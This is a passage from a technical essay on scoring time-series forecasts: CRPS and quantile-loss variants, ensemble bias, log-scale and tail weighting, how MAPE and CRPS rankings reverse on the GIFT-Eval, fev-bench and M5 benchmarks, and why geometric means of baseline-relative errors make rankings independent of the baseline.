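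Write $\bar{L}_{i,t}$ for the average of the nine losses on series $i$ at step $t$. For a task with $N$ series and a horizon of $H$, the two measures are

$$\text{WQL} = \frac{\sum_{i,t} \bar{L}_{i,t}}{\sum_{i,t} |y_{i,t}|}, \qquad \text{SQL} = \frac{1}{NH}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{a_i}\sum_{t} \bar{L}_{i,t},$$

where $a_i$ is the average past error for series $i$. The SQL formula that Shchur and colleagues print adds up the nine losses instead of averaging them, but the missing factor cancels when the benchmark divides by the baseline's score.

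WQL adds up the losses of all series before dividing, whereas SQL divides within each series first. The difference matters when a task mixes large and small series, as in this invented example:

| | Large district | Small district |
|---|---|---|
| Average demand (MW) | 1,000 | 10 |
| Average past error of the seasonal naive (MW) | 50 | 1 |
| Model A, average quantile loss (MW) | 30 | 1.0 |
| Model B, average quantile loss (MW) | 33 | 0.5 |

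Model A has a WQL of 31/1,010, or 3.07%, and model B has 33.5/1,010, or 3.32%, so A wins. On SQL, A scores (0.60 + 1.00)/2 = 0.80 and B scores (0.66 + 0.50)/2 = 0.58, so B wins easily. Halving the loss in the small district barely changes WQL because that district accounts for only about 3% of A's total loss.

A company that buys electricity for the whole city would probably prefer WQL, since a 3 MW error costs it the same in any series. Someone testing a general-purpose model has more reason to use SQL, because each series is a separate test of the model's ability and the series' size in megawatts doesn't matter. On GIFT-Eval, large series dominate only within a task, because the leaderboard divides each task's score by the baseline's score before combining tasks.

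WQL can also be biased toward low forecasts because its denominator contains the outcomes. With a single test value, the bias is the same as MAPE's, but it nearly disappears with thousands of values because no single outcome changes the denominator much. SQL, like MASE, avoids this bias.

### The penalty for small samples

Some models output random draws from their predictive distribution, and weather services run a simulation many times with slightly different starting conditions. Meteorologists call such a set of forecasts an ensemble. With $m$ draws $x_1, \dots, x_m$, the standard calculation puts them into the second form of CRPS:

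$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}|x_i-y| - \frac{1}{2m^2}\sum_{i,j}|x_i-x_j|.$$

The double sum pairs each draw with itself as well as with the others. Those $m$ distances are all zero, so the formula understates the spread of the distribution by a factor of $(m-1)/m$. For 20 draws from the true standard normal distribution, the expected score is

$$1.128 - 0.564 \times \tfrac{19}{20} = 0.592,$$

compared with 0.564 for the distribution itself. The excess is 5% with 20 draws and 1% with 100. Even 1% is more than the gap that separates some neighbours at the top of GIFT-Eval.

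The formula also rewards overconfidence. In this example, a forecaster limited to 20 draws gets the best expected score by drawing from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.91 instead of 1. With two draws, the best standard deviation is 0.38. Ferro's *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* gives a simpler case, in which an event has a probability of one in four and the ensemble has a single member. Always predicting "no" gets an expected Brier score of 0.25, which is better than the 0.375 from drawing the prediction at random using the true probability.

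Ferro calls a score fair if the expected score is best when the draws come from the same distribution as the outcome. The standard CRPS formula is unfair. The fair version replaces $2m^2$ with $2m(m-1)$, so the average excludes pairs that match a draw with itself. The expected score then returns to 0.564 for any ensemble of at least two draws.

*Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) recommends such corrections when ensembles differ in size or when the evaluator wants to judge the underlying distribution. If users will only receive 20 draws, the uncorrected score may better describe what they get, because it includes the sampling error of a small ensemble.

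Quantile-based scoring doesn't have this bias when the model outputs its quantiles directly, because the forecast involves no random sampling. The nine-level score of 0.617 differs from 0.564 because of the choice of levels, which is the same for every model. The bias returns if the quantiles are estimated from a model's random draws. By a large-sample approximation, this raises the expected nine-level score of a perfect standard normal forecast by about 5% with 20 draws and 1% with 100. The simplest remedy is to take more draws.

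Using the fair formula on predicted quantiles would be a mistake, because they are deliberately spaced rather than drawn at random. With that formula, the nine true quantiles of a standard normal would get an expected score of 0.52, which is better than the true distribution can achieve. *Ensemble forecasts*, part of the documentation for the scoring package scoringrules, explains that the right formula depends on what the ensemble members represent.

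### Size and the logarithmic scale

Even a perfect forecast has a larger CRPS when the outcome is harder to predict. For a normal distribution the expected score is $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, and standard deviations tend to grow with the quantity being forecast. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) found that the score for two-week-ahead case forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub grew roughly as the predicted median to the power 0.88. A country with ten times as many cases therefore had a score about 7.5 times as high.

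Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, argue that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur deserves a larger penalty than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. Bosse and colleagues reply that absolute errors give little weight to forecasts of a new wave while numbers are still low, which may be when decision-makers most need a warning.

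They propose taking logarithms of the forecast and the outcome before computing CRPS. Predicting half the actual value then receives the same penalty whether that value is large or small, so the score measures relative error. Unlike MAPE, it does not favour low forecasts, since the true distribution still has the best expected score and its median is still the best point forecast. Evaluators can reuse existing quantile forecasts, because taking the logarithm of each quantile gives the quantiles of the log-transformed forecast.

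Bosse and colleagues rescored seven models on the log scale, using forecasts for 32 countries from March 2021 to December 2022. The models' ranking on individual forecasts mostly stayed the same, but their ranking by average score changed noticeably. Models were penalized most for predicting further growth after a peak on the original scale, while the log scale penalized them more for missing the start of an upswing. The Hub's combined forecast ranked first on both scales.

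Taking the logarithm of the CRPS values, instead of the data before scoring, makes the score improper. In a simulation with a lognormal outcome whose log-scale standard deviation was 1, reporting a standard deviation of 0.9 gave the best score, so an overconfident forecast scored better than the correct one.

Zeros are the main practical difficulty with the log scale. Bosse and colleagues added 1 to every count before taking logarithms, which mainly affects small counts. A forecast of 200 against an outcome of 400 has a log error of 0.69 with or without the extra 1, but for a forecast of 2 against an outcome of 4, the error falls from 0.69 to 0.51. Adding 0.001 instead gave the smallest countries the most weight. Like MAPE, the log scale works best for quantities that stay well above zero.

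### Errors in the tails

CRPS gives little weight to rare outcomes. For a perfect normal forecast, the quantile levels below 10% and above 90% make up a fifth of all levels but contribute only 7% of the expected score. In the earlier table, halving the standard deviation raised CRPS by 8%, from 0.564 to 0.610. With nine quantile levels, the increase is about 6%. Yet that forecast's 98% intervals would miss the actual value 24% of the time.

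The main alternative to CRPS is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the forecast's probability density at the actual value. It can reverse the CRPS ranking. For the standard normal outcome, the forecast with half the true standard deviation has a lower, and therefore better, CRPS than the one with twice the true value (0.610 against 0.656). The wide forecast has the better log score, 1.74 against 2.23, because the narrow one gives almost no probability to outcomes that regularly occur.

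Bracher and colleagues found the same pattern among 26 models in the 2016/17 FluSight influenza forecasting challenge. Two of them did fairly well on CRPS but exceptionally badly on the log score. Their central predictions were accurate, but their tails were too light. The same three models nevertheless ranked best on every score.

A lenient score like CRPS has advantages over the log score, which is infinite if a forecast gives zero probability to what happens. One such forecast can outweigh the rest of a season's scores. FluSight limited this effect by capping the penalty at 10, but the cap made the score improper. An evaluator also can't compute the log score from a list of quantiles without guessing the shape of the tails.

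The log score also ignores distance. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts, with means of 60 and 80, for an outcome of 190. The first has the better log score because its tail is slightly heavier, but the second has the lower average quantile loss (87.8 against 103.9) because its quantiles are closer to 190. If the outcome were the number of hospital beds needed, the second forecast would have been more useful, since its 95% quantile was 128 beds and the first's was only 118.

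Someone who cares mainly about high values might score only the days on which they occurred. This is improper because it rewards forecasters for predicting extremes every day. A threshold-weighted CRPS avoids the problem by multiplying the squared gap at each threshold $x$ by a weight $w(x)$ chosen in advance:

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w(x)\,\bigl(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}\bigr)^2\,dx.$$

A grid operator could set the weight to 1 for thresholds above 600 MW and 0 for those below. Every day counts toward the score, and on days when demand stays low, the score penalizes a forecast for giving too much probability to high demand. The true distribution still has the best expected score, because the earlier proof applies to each threshold separately.

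Threshold weighting doesn't necessarily increase the relative penalty for errors in the tails. If the weight covers only the top 10% of a standard normal distribution, the forecast with half the true standard deviation scores about 5% worse than the true distribution, compared with 8% worse on ordinary CRPS. The gap is smaller because the forecast's error adds the square of a small probability to the score, and this shrinks faster in the tail than the unavoidable part of the score.

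Weighting extreme quantile levels is more effective in this case. At the 99% level, the overconfident forecast's expected quantile loss is 2.7 times that of the true distribution. Estimating the loss at this level takes far more data, since only one outcome in a hundred should exceed a correct 99% quantile. For an operator deciding how much spare capacity to keep, this loss is still a more relevant check than the nine-level average, and it only requires forecasts to include the 99% quantile.

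## When point errors and CRPS rank models differently

Suppose tomorrow's value is normally distributed with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and three models forecast it. Model A gives the single number 10. Model B gives a normal distribution centred on 10, but its standard deviation of 0.25 is far too small. Model C has the right standard deviation and centres its distribution on 10.5. If the evaluator uses each median as the point forecast, the expected scores are:

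| Model | Forecast | MAPE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, with no spread | 8.1% | 0.80 |
| B | Normal, mean 10, standard deviation 0.25 | 8.1% | 0.68 |
| C | Normal, mean 10.5, standard deviation 1 | 9.5% | 0.63 |

C comes last on MAPE and first on CRPS. Dividing the expected absolute error by 10 approximates MAPE, because the outcome is rarely far from 10. The expected absolute error is 0.80 for a forecast of 10 and 0.90 for a forecast of 10.5, so the MAPEs are about 8% and 9%. C's exact MAPE is higher than 9% because the low outcomes, which have the smallest denominators, are also furthest from 10.5.

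For CRPS, let $b$ be the error in the centre and $s$ the forecast's standard deviation. A random draw from the forecast then differs from the outcome by a normal variable with mean $b$ and standard deviation $v = \sqrt{1+s^2}$, so the second form of CRPS gives

$$E\,\text{CRPS} = b\,\bigl(2\Phi(b/v)-1\bigr) + 2v\,\varphi(b/v) - \frac{s}{\sqrt{\pi}}.$$

The true distribution would have a CRPS of 0.56. C's misplaced centre adds 0.07 to that, B's narrow spread adds 0.12, and A's missing spread adds 0.23. Of these faults, only C's misplaced centre affects MAPE. C's centre would have to be wrong by 0.93, almost one standard deviation, for its CRPS to rise to A's.

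MAPE and CRPS can also rank models differently when one model's distribution is exactly right. For the earlier lognormal outcome with $\sigma = 1$, that model has an expected CRPS of 0.86, while a model that always predicts 0.37 has an expected CRPS of 1.32. The constant prediction still has a lower MAPE, 68% compared with 113%, if the evaluator scores the correct model's median, because the median doesn't minimize expected MAPE.

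### Reversals in the GIFT-Eval tables

The next table lists the best method in each domain from Aksu and colleagues' 2024 results, with MAPE and CRPS relative to the seasonal naive forecast. Chronos, TimesFM and Moirai are foundation models from Amazon, Google and Salesforce. N-BEATS, PatchTST and TFT (the Temporal Fusion Transformer) are neural networks that the evaluators trained separately for each task.

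| Domain | Lowest MAPE | Lowest CRPS | Best average rank by CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics and finance | Chronos-Large, 0.799 | TimesFM, 0.729 | Moirai-Large, 3.17 |
| Energy | Moirai-Large, 0.891 | Moirai-Large, 0.626 | Moirai-Large, 5.38 |
| Healthcare | Chronos-Large, 0.662 | Chronos-Large, 0.531 | Chronos-Large, 4.20 |
| Nature | Chronos-Large, 0.722 | Moirai-Large, 0.378 | Moirai-Large, 4.13 |
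| Sales | Moirai-Base, 0.668 | TFT, 0.364 | TimesFM, 2.75 |
| Transport | N-BEATS, 0.760 | Moirai-Base, 0.478 | TFT, 4.80 |
| Web and cloud operations | PatchTST, 0.602 | PatchTST, 0.518 | PatchTST, 3.95 |

MAPE and CRPS have different winners in four of the seven domains. The most striking reversal is in transport, where N-BEATS has the lowest MAPE but an average CRPS rank of only 12.6 among 21 entries. Moirai-Base, which wins on CRPS, is ninth on MAPE among the 18 methods in the domain table.

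Much of this probably comes from how Aksu and colleagues scored point models. When a model couldn't easily produce probabilities, they treated its point forecast as a random sample of size one. All nine quantiles then equal that forecast, so the CRPS reduces to the absolute error, as it does for any point forecast. N-BEATS, which normally outputs one number per step, was very likely scored this way.

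With nine levels, adding a correct normal spread to a point forecast lowers its expected score by 23%, from 0.798 to 0.617 in the earlier comparison. Applying the same reduction to N-BEATS's relative CRPS of 0.641 gives about 0.50, which would move it from 13th to third of the 18 methods. This rough correction assumes one-sample scoring on all 15 Transport tasks and approximately normal errors, so the exact rank is unreliable, but it suggests that the missing distribution accounts for most of the gap.

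The training loss may also have helped N-BEATS on MAPE. The evaluators searched over several settings, including whether to train with MASE, MAPE or symmetric MAPE, apparently for this network. On any task where the search selected MAPE, N-BEATS would have learned to make the low forecasts that MAPE favours. The pattern also extends beyond Transport. Across all tasks with one variable per series, N-BEATS ranks first on MAPE and 15th of 18 on CRPS.

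In the Sales domain, Moirai's three sizes take the first three places on MAPE but only 9th, 11th and 15th on CRPS. One-sample scoring can't explain this gap, because Moirai outputs a full distribution. One plausible explanation is a biased centre, since sales data often contain small counts, for which a median that is too low can improve MAPE. Another is a poor spread. The domain has only four tasks, and the published scores are not enough to determine the cause.

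In web and cloud operations, TFT ranks third on CRPS but 17th of 18 on MAPE, with an error 35% above the seasonal naive's. The poor MAPE rank is more likely due to the measure than to the model, because server workloads can fall close to zero, which greatly inflates MAPE but barely affects the benchmark's CRPS.

### CatBoost and TFT on fev-bench

MAPE plays no part in the reversals on fev-bench. Its point measure, MASE, and its probabilistic measure, SQL, both reward a correct median, so a disagreement between them points to the rest of the distribution. Shchur and colleagues report these scores for four of their 21 models:

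| Model | Win rate, MASE | Skill score, MASE | Win rate, SQL | Skill score, SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 52.4% | 23.7% | 34.4% | 23.0% |
| LightGBM | 49.4% | 21.7% | 31.8% | 21.0% |
| TFT | 45.7% | 20.5% | 51.4% | 32.2% |
| AutoETS | 33.1% | 2.3% | 33.0% | −26.8% |

CatBoost, which builds its forecasts from many small decision trees, has a higher win rate than TFT on MASE but a clearly lower one on SQL. The skill scores reverse in the same way. The win rates cover comparisons with all 20 other models, so they don't show how often CatBoost beat TFT directly.

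CatBoost's skill score hardly changes between the two measures, while TFT's rises by almost 12 points. This is probably because TFT learns to output quantiles, whereas the evaluators ran CatBoost and LightGBM recursively. A recursive model predicts one step, treats the prediction as data, and predicts the next, which naturally produces a single path of numbers. This weakness comes from the setup and needn't apply to decision trees in general, since LightGBM can also minimise quantile loss directly.

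AutoETS, an automatic version of exponential smoothing, differs in that its win rate is almost the same on both measures, but its skill score is 29 points lower on CRPS. Very bad quantiles on a few tasks would produce this pattern, because a large loss counts the same as a narrow one in a win rate.

### Finding the cause

An evaluator who has the full predictive distributions can first check whether the reversal comes from scoring the wrong point. The evaluator rescores each model with the point that suits each error: the median for MASE, the mean for squared error, and the median of the distribution reweighted by $1/y$ for MAPE. If the reversal then disappears, the choice of point caused it. In the lognormal example, rescoring lowers the correct model's MAPE from 113% to 68%, level with the constant answer. For model C, the suitable point is about 10.4, and using it lowers MAPE only from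 9.5% to 9.1%. Model A still has a lower MAPE, at 8.1%, so C's centre is wrong.

Next, the evaluator can compare each model's CRPS with the CRPS of its median alone, which is the absolute error. The reduction measures how much the spread helps. Counting how often outcomes fall below each predicted quantile then shows what is wrong with the distribution:

| Forecast | CRPS of the median alone | CRPS | Reduction | Outcomes below the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles | Coverage of the 80% interval |
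|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.80 | 0.56 | 29% | 10%, 50%, 90% | 80% |
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0% | 50%, 50%, 50% | 0% |
| B | 0.80 | 0.68 | 15% | 37%, 50%, 63% | 25% |
| C | 0.90 | 0.63 | 29% | 22%, 69%, 96% | 75% |

Interval coverage makes B's problem obvious but barely shows C's, because C's intervals cover 75% of outcomes, close to the intended 80%. With 100 independent outcomes, coverage has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so C could easily pass a coverage check. C's problem is much clearer from the share of outcomes below its median, which is 69% instead of the expected 50%.

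A calibration plot graphs these observed shares against the intended probability at every level. A calibrated model follows the diagonal. C's curve lies above it throughout because its forecasts are too high. B's curve starts above the diagonal and ends below it, and A's is a horizontal line at 50%. The evaluator should also draw the plot for separate groups of series, since forecasts that are too high in one group and too low in another can look calibrated when the groups are combined.

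A model that gives only point forecasts should be retested with a distribution before it is rejected. The evaluator can build one by collecting the model's errors at earlier forecast origins and adding their quantiles to each new point forecast. With enough past errors, A's CRPS would fall from 0.80 to about 0.56, the best of the three. A also has the most accurate point forecasts, so rejecting it for its original CRPS would mean losing them because of a fault that is easy to fix.

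Plotting forecasts can reveal problems that don't show up in the scores. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), who built the TIME benchmark, found that foundation models often predict nearly constant lines for highly variable series, and that these lines can score well on both MASE and CRPS. In one example, TimesFM-2.5 had a MASE of 0.662 although its forecast missed the series' distinct spikes. But if nobody can predict when a spike will come, the correct median may well be flat, and the chance of a spike should appear in the upper quantiles.

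### Separate contests in the M5 competition

The M5 competition of 2020 judged point forecasts and uncertainty separately on the same data. Teams forecast 28 days of unit sales at Walmart for 42,840 series, ranging from one product in one store to the total for ten stores. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, explain that absolute error would have favoured forecasts near zero, because many products sell only occasionally. The organisers wanted average sales, so they chose the root mean squared scaled error:

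$$\text{RMSSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\frac{1}{h}\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+h}(y_t-\hat{y}_t)^2}{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n}(y_t-y_{t-1})^2}},$$

where $n$ is the number of past days and $h$ is 28. They weighted the series by recent sales in dollars.

*The M5 uncertainty competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2022) describes the second contest, which covered the same series. Teams supplied nine quantiles: the median and the ends of the central 50%, 67%, 95% and 99% intervals. The organisers scored them with a scaled quantile loss. In the earlier example of an item that sells 10 units on one day in five, the best entry in the accuracy contest is the mean, 2 units, while the correct median in the uncertainty contest is zero. If a single contest had scored one number both ways, teams would have been unsure which to submit.

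In the accuracy contest, 36% of the 5,507 teams beat the seasonal naive forecast, and only 7.5% beat the best benchmark, a form of exponential smoothing. The five prizewinners were the only teams to beat that benchmark by more than 20%. YeonJun In, an undergraduate at Kyung Hee University, won first prize, according to the University of Nicosia's *M5 conference* page.

Lokad, a supply-chain software company whose team finished fifth in the uncertainty contest, reports that 909 teams entered. It also reports coming first on the most detailed series, those for one product in one store. These make up 71% of the series but determined only a twelfth of the score, because the organisers weighted all 12 levels of aggregation equally. According to notes from the *M5 Competition Virtual Awards Ceremony* (2020), improvements were largest in the middle of the distribution and marginal or even negative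 in the tails. A retailer that wants to run out of stock on only one day in a hundred would have gained little from these improvements.

According to the same notes, Chris Fry of Google was concerned that all the results rest on a single 28-day period. M5 also can't show how often the two measures would have reversed the order of the same forecasts, because teams could submit different forecasts to each contest.

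### One measure or several

Forecasters disagree about whether an evaluator should name one measure in advance or report several. Gneiting's advice to announce the measure, or the summary it rewards, supports naming one. Shchur and colleagues also warn that combining conflicting measures within a task makes its objective ambiguous. The M competitions moved toward a single measure. The first three used several, M4 averaged symmetric MAPE and a variant of MASE, and the M5 accuracy contest used one.

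Naming a measure in advance also prevents developers from choosing a favourable one after seeing the results. If ten equally good models were compared on four unrelated measures, each would have a 34% chance of coming first on at least one. Real measures are correlated, so the chance would be lower, but still above the 10% for a single measure.

No single measure covers what users need, so there is a case for using several. Hyndman (2026), in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, argues that an aggregate score can hide wide variation in performance on the kind of series a particular business has. He adds that a model with a narrow lead on MASE may be the wrong choice if it takes ten times as long to run. Qiao and colleagues found that rankings on TIME changed when they averaged over individual variables instead of tasks, and concluded that one leaderboard position isn't enough.

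Much of the conflict goes away if evaluators use a separate forecast for each measure. MASE and SQL are compatible because the median, the best point forecast for MASE, is already one of the nine quantiles, so distorting it would not improve a model's score. MASE and MAPE conflict when an evaluator applies both to the same point forecast, but not when each has its own. A public benchmark with many kinds of users can therefore publish several rankings, provided it announces all of them beforehand and states which summary each one scores. A grid operator choosing a model to set its spare capacity can make quantile loss at the 99% level the deciding measure and use the others to find out why a model lost.

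## Dividing by a naive baseline and averaging the ratios

An error measure gives each model one error per task, but these errors are hard to average across tasks. A MASE of 1.2 can be excellent on a series that has just turned volatile and poor on a steady one. Evaluators therefore use the relative error, $E_{rj}/E_{r\beta}$, where $E_{rj}$ is model $j$'s error on task $r$ and $E_{r\beta}$ is the baseline's error on the same task.

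MASE already divides by the seasonal naive forecast's error, so GIFT-Eval and fev-bench divide twice. The first division uses the naive forecast's error on data before the forecast origin, and the second uses its error over the forecast period. Suppose the seasonal naive missed a city's electricity demand by 25 MW on average in the past. In a volatile test week, it misses by 40 MW and the model misses by 30 MW. The model's MASE is 1.2 and the baseline's is 1.6, so the relative error is 0.75. The model beat the baseline in the test week even though its MASE is above 1.

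With a single series, the past error cancels and the relative error is just 30/40. With several series it stays in the formula as a weight:

$$\text{relative MASE} = \frac{\sum_i \text{MAE}_i / a_i}{\sum_i \text{MAE}_i^{\text{naive}} / a_i},$$

where $\text{MAE}_i$ is the mean absolute error on series $i$ and $a_i$ is the past error.

### Arithmetic and geometric means

Suppose model A has half of model B's error on one task and double on another. Either model can serve as the baseline:

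| | A ÷ B | B ÷ A |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Task 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Arithmetic mean | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Geometric mean | 1 | 1 |

By the arithmetic mean of the ratios, whichever of A and B is not the baseline is 25% worse than the other. The geometric mean is 1 with either baseline, so A and B tie.

The arithmetic mean favours the baseline because a good result can lower a ratio from 1 to 0 at most, while a bad one can raise it without limit. *Measuring forecasting accuracy* (Davydenko and Fildes, 2013) criticises MASE for this. An earlier version, *Measuring the Accuracy of Judgmental Adjustments to SKU-level Demand Forecasts* (Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero, 2010), shows that MASE is equivalent to an arithmetic average of relative errors across series. The criticism still partly applies to current benchmarks, which use the geometric mean across tasks but average the scaled errors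 of the series arithmetically within each task.

When a third method is the baseline, the choice of that method can reverse the order of two models under the arithmetic mean. Suppose A has errors of 10 and 40 on two tasks, and B has errors of 20 and 20. Against a baseline with errors of 20 and 100, A averages 0.45 and B averages 0.60. Against one with errors of 50 and 40, A averages 0.60 and B averages 0.45. The order changes because the arithmetic mean of the ratios weights the model's error on each task by $1/E_{r\beta}$, so a task on which the baseline does very well gets a large weight. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* warns of this effect and of the opposite one, in which a baseline's large errors hide those of the model.

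According to *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Armstrong and Collopy recommended geometric means in 1992, as did Fildes. They divided each error by the error of a last-value forecast at the same step, which requires dividing by zero whenever that forecast is exactly right. Davydenko and Fildes mostly avoid this by averaging the errors on each series before dividing. They then take a geometric mean across series, giving more weight to series with more forecasts.

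Their application shows that the baseline doesn't have to be naive. A European maker of household products used software to produce 6,882 monthly sales forecasts, and experts adjusted 69% of them. To test whether the adjustments helped, Davydenko and Fildes used the software's forecasts as the baseline. The adjustments improved accuracy on average when it was measured by the geometric mean of relative errors, but reduced it on some traditional measures.

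### Why the baseline cancels

The geometric mean of a model's relative errors over $R$ tasks splits into two factors:

$$G_j = \left(\prod_{r=1}^{R} \frac{E_{rj}}{E_{r\beta}}\right)^{1/R} = \frac{\left(\prod_r E_{rj}\right)^{1/R}}{\left(\prod_r E_{r\beta}\right)^{1/R}}.$$

The denominator is the same for every model. Changing the baseline multiplies all the scores by one constant, so the order can't change, and neither can the ratio between two models:

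$$\frac{G_A}{G_B} = \left(\prod_{r=1}^{R} \frac{E_{rA}}{E_{rB}}\right)^{1/R}.$$

Fleming and Wallace made this case for computer benchmarks in 1986, and Shchur and colleagues cite them to support the fev-bench skill score, $1 - G_j$. *From Jumps to Signatures* (2026) writes out the same cancellation to compare models that generate event times.

*One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026), which is about measuring computer performance, concludes that dividing by a baseline is "unnecessary at best". This is correct for ranking, since an evaluator could take the geometric mean of raw errors in megawatts, shop items and website visits and get the same order. But dividing by the baseline makes the score readable, because "34% below the seasonal naive" is easier to interpret than a number that combines those units.

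Skill scores are best compared by dividing the relative errors behind them. Skill scores of 50% and 40% correspond to relative errors of 0.50 and 0.60, so the second model's errors are 20% higher, although the scores differ by only 10 percentage points. *Performance Metrics (Error Measures) in Machine Learning Regression, Forecasting and Prognostics* (2018) credits Makridakis and Hibon with pointing out this advantage of geometric means in 1995.

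The proof assumes that every model has the same divisor. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (2026) reports that its own first analysis broke this assumption when comparing a company's rule for blending forecasts with single methods. It divided the single methods' errors by the seasonal naive's root mean squared error, but divided the blend's errors by the seasonal naive's mean absolute error, which is smaller. This made the blend look much worse than doing nothing, with an apparently overwhelming test statistic. The mismatched divisors caused the whole effect, and correcting them reversed the finding.

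Clipping can also stop the baseline from cancelling out. Shchur and colleagues replace ratios below 0.01 with 0.01 and ratios above 100 with 100, and they state that the ranking is independent of the baseline only while no ratio reaches these limits. Suppose A has errors of 1 and 1.5 on two tasks and B has errors of 2 and 1. A has the lower geometric mean, 1.22 against 1.41. If the baseline's errors are 400 and 2, both ratios on the first task fall below 0.01 and clipping makes them equal. B then ranks first because it has the lower error on the second task. But clipping also limits how much any single task can affect the average. With 100 tasks, one result can raise the average relative error by at most 4.7%, or lower it by at most 4.5%, compared with a tie with the baseline on that task.

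One objection to the geometric mean, whatever the baseline, is that halving the error counts the same on every task, however little the error costs. If a company knows what a unit of error costs on each of its own series, it should add up the costs instead. This isn't possible for a public benchmark, which has no such costs.

### AutoETS and Crossformer

In 2024, Aksu and colleagues averaged relative errors arithmetically over GIFT-Eval's 97 tasks. AutoETS, the automatic exponential smoothing method, got a mean relative CRPS of $1.42 \times 10^{23}$. Nearly all of this came from one task, hourly electricity use over the long horizon, where it scored $1.38 \times 10^{25}$, which divided by 97 gives the published mean. The MAPE of its median forecasts on that task was only 93% above the baseline's, so its predictive distribution must have been extremely wide.

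Without the electricity task, the mean would still have been near ten trillion because of another large failure in the transport results. A geometric mean would have been less affected, but the electricity task alone would still have multiplied AutoETS's score by 1.8 compared with tying the baseline on that task. Clipping the ratios at 100, as fev-bench does, would have reduced this factor to 1.05.

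Crossformer, a neural network for series with several variables, has a mean relative MAPE of about three billion, all of it from the 32 energy tasks. Yet it has the best CRPS on 16 of the 97 tasks, more than any other model, with Moirai-Large next at 12. Its average CRPS rank is only 13.6 of 21, and it comes last on all six tasks in economics and finance. A user could still learn something from its 16 wins, which the arithmetic mean hides.

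Aksu and colleagues put both methods in an appendix to keep their main tables readable. They also suspected that certain datasets had too much influence on the averages. Ranking the models on each task limits the effect of such outliers, as does the geometric mean, which the leaderboard later adopted.

### When the baseline fails on a task

Very small ratios can also distort a geometric mean. GIFT-Eval's bizitobs_application data records business and IT activity every ten seconds, and the benchmark uses it at several horizons. These are some of the 2024 results:

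| Method | Relative CRPS, 900 steps (long) | Rank of 21 | Relative CRPS, 600 steps (medium) | Rank of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-Small | 0.096 | 13 | 1.86 | 14 |
| Moirai-Large | 0.106 | 14 | 1.83 | 13 |
| TimesFM | 0.132 | 17 | 3.25 | 20 |
| AutoETS | 0.276 | 18 | 3.84 | 21 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.00 | 20 | 1.00 | 3 |

The four models keep roughly the same ranks, while the seasonal naive moves from 20th to third. On the medium task, only AutoTheta, another automatic statistical method, clearly beats it. On the long task, almost every method beats it, and AutoTheta ranks first at 0.037. Relative to the four models' errors, the baseline's error is 14 to 25 times as large on the long task as on the medium one, although the horizon is only 50% longer.

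Chance may have played a large part, because the long task appears to depend on a single stretch of two and a half hours. The benchmark's series sampled every ten seconds have about 8,800 readings on average, and a tenth of that is less than one 900-step forecast.

The baseline's failure improves almost everyone's headline number. PatchTST's relative CRPS of 0.056 on this task lowers its 97-task geometric mean by 2.9% compared with a tie. The task also affects the comparison between models. AutoTheta's error is about a third of Moirai-Large's, and

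$$\left(\frac{0.106}{0.0365}\right)^{1/97} = 1.011,$$

so this one task moves their relative standing by 1.1%. That is more than twice the gap in relative MASE between Timestral-209M and t0-gamma, the best models from two competing developers in October 2026.

This 1.1% arises because a geometric mean counts a threefold difference in full, even when both models have removed about 90% or more of the baseline's error. The failed baseline doesn't contribute, because it cancels when the two models are compared. With an arithmetic mean, the difference would have almost no effect, since the ratios differ by 0.07, which changes a 97-task average by 0.0007. Which mean is fairer depends on whether the remaining errors matter to anyone, and judging that requires the errors in their original units.

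In the extreme case, a model that predicts a closed shop's zero sales exactly has an error of zero. Its geometric mean is then zero and its skill score 100%, whatever it did elsewhere. *Performance Metrics* treats the geometric mean as undefined in this case. *xRFM* (2025), which presents a model for tabular data, uses a shifted geometric mean that adds 0.01 to every error before taking logarithms:

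$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log(0.01 + \varepsilon_i)\right),$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the error on dataset $i$. Applied to the relative errors here, this shift would reduce the effect of the long task only from 1.1% to 0.9%. A shift of 0.1 would reduce it to 0.4%. But the baseline no longer cancels once the evaluator adds a constant to the ratios, so the shift has the same drawback as clipping. A simpler precaution is to recompute the ranking with each task left out in turn and report any change at the top.

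### The baseline's predictive distribution

The seasonal naive forecast is a single number per step, so a benchmark that scores CRPS has to give it a spread. The usual method starts from the standard deviation $\sigma$ of its past errors. If the changes from one season to the next are independent, a forecast several seasons ahead accumulates several of them, and its standard deviation at lead time $h$ is

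$$\sigma_h = \sigma\sqrt{\lceil h/m \rceil},$$

where $m$ is the length of the season and the brackets mean rounding up. For hourly data with a daily season, the spread on day 30 is 5.5 times the spread on day 1.

This is right for a series that drifts. For a series that varies randomly around a fixed daily pattern, copying an old day is no worse after 30 days than after one, so the correct spread stays at $\sigma$. The next table takes such a series, with normal errors and a 30-day horizon. It shows how the baseline's spread affects the skill of a model whose CRPS is 40% below that of a correct baseline:

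| Baseline's spread | Baseline's expected CRPS | Model's relative CRPS | Model's skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.56σ | 0.60 | 40% |
| None | 0.80σ | 0.42 | 58% |
| Growing by the formula | 0.99σ | 0.34 | 66% |

The model and its forecasts are the same in all three rows. Here the growing spread is worse than none at all.

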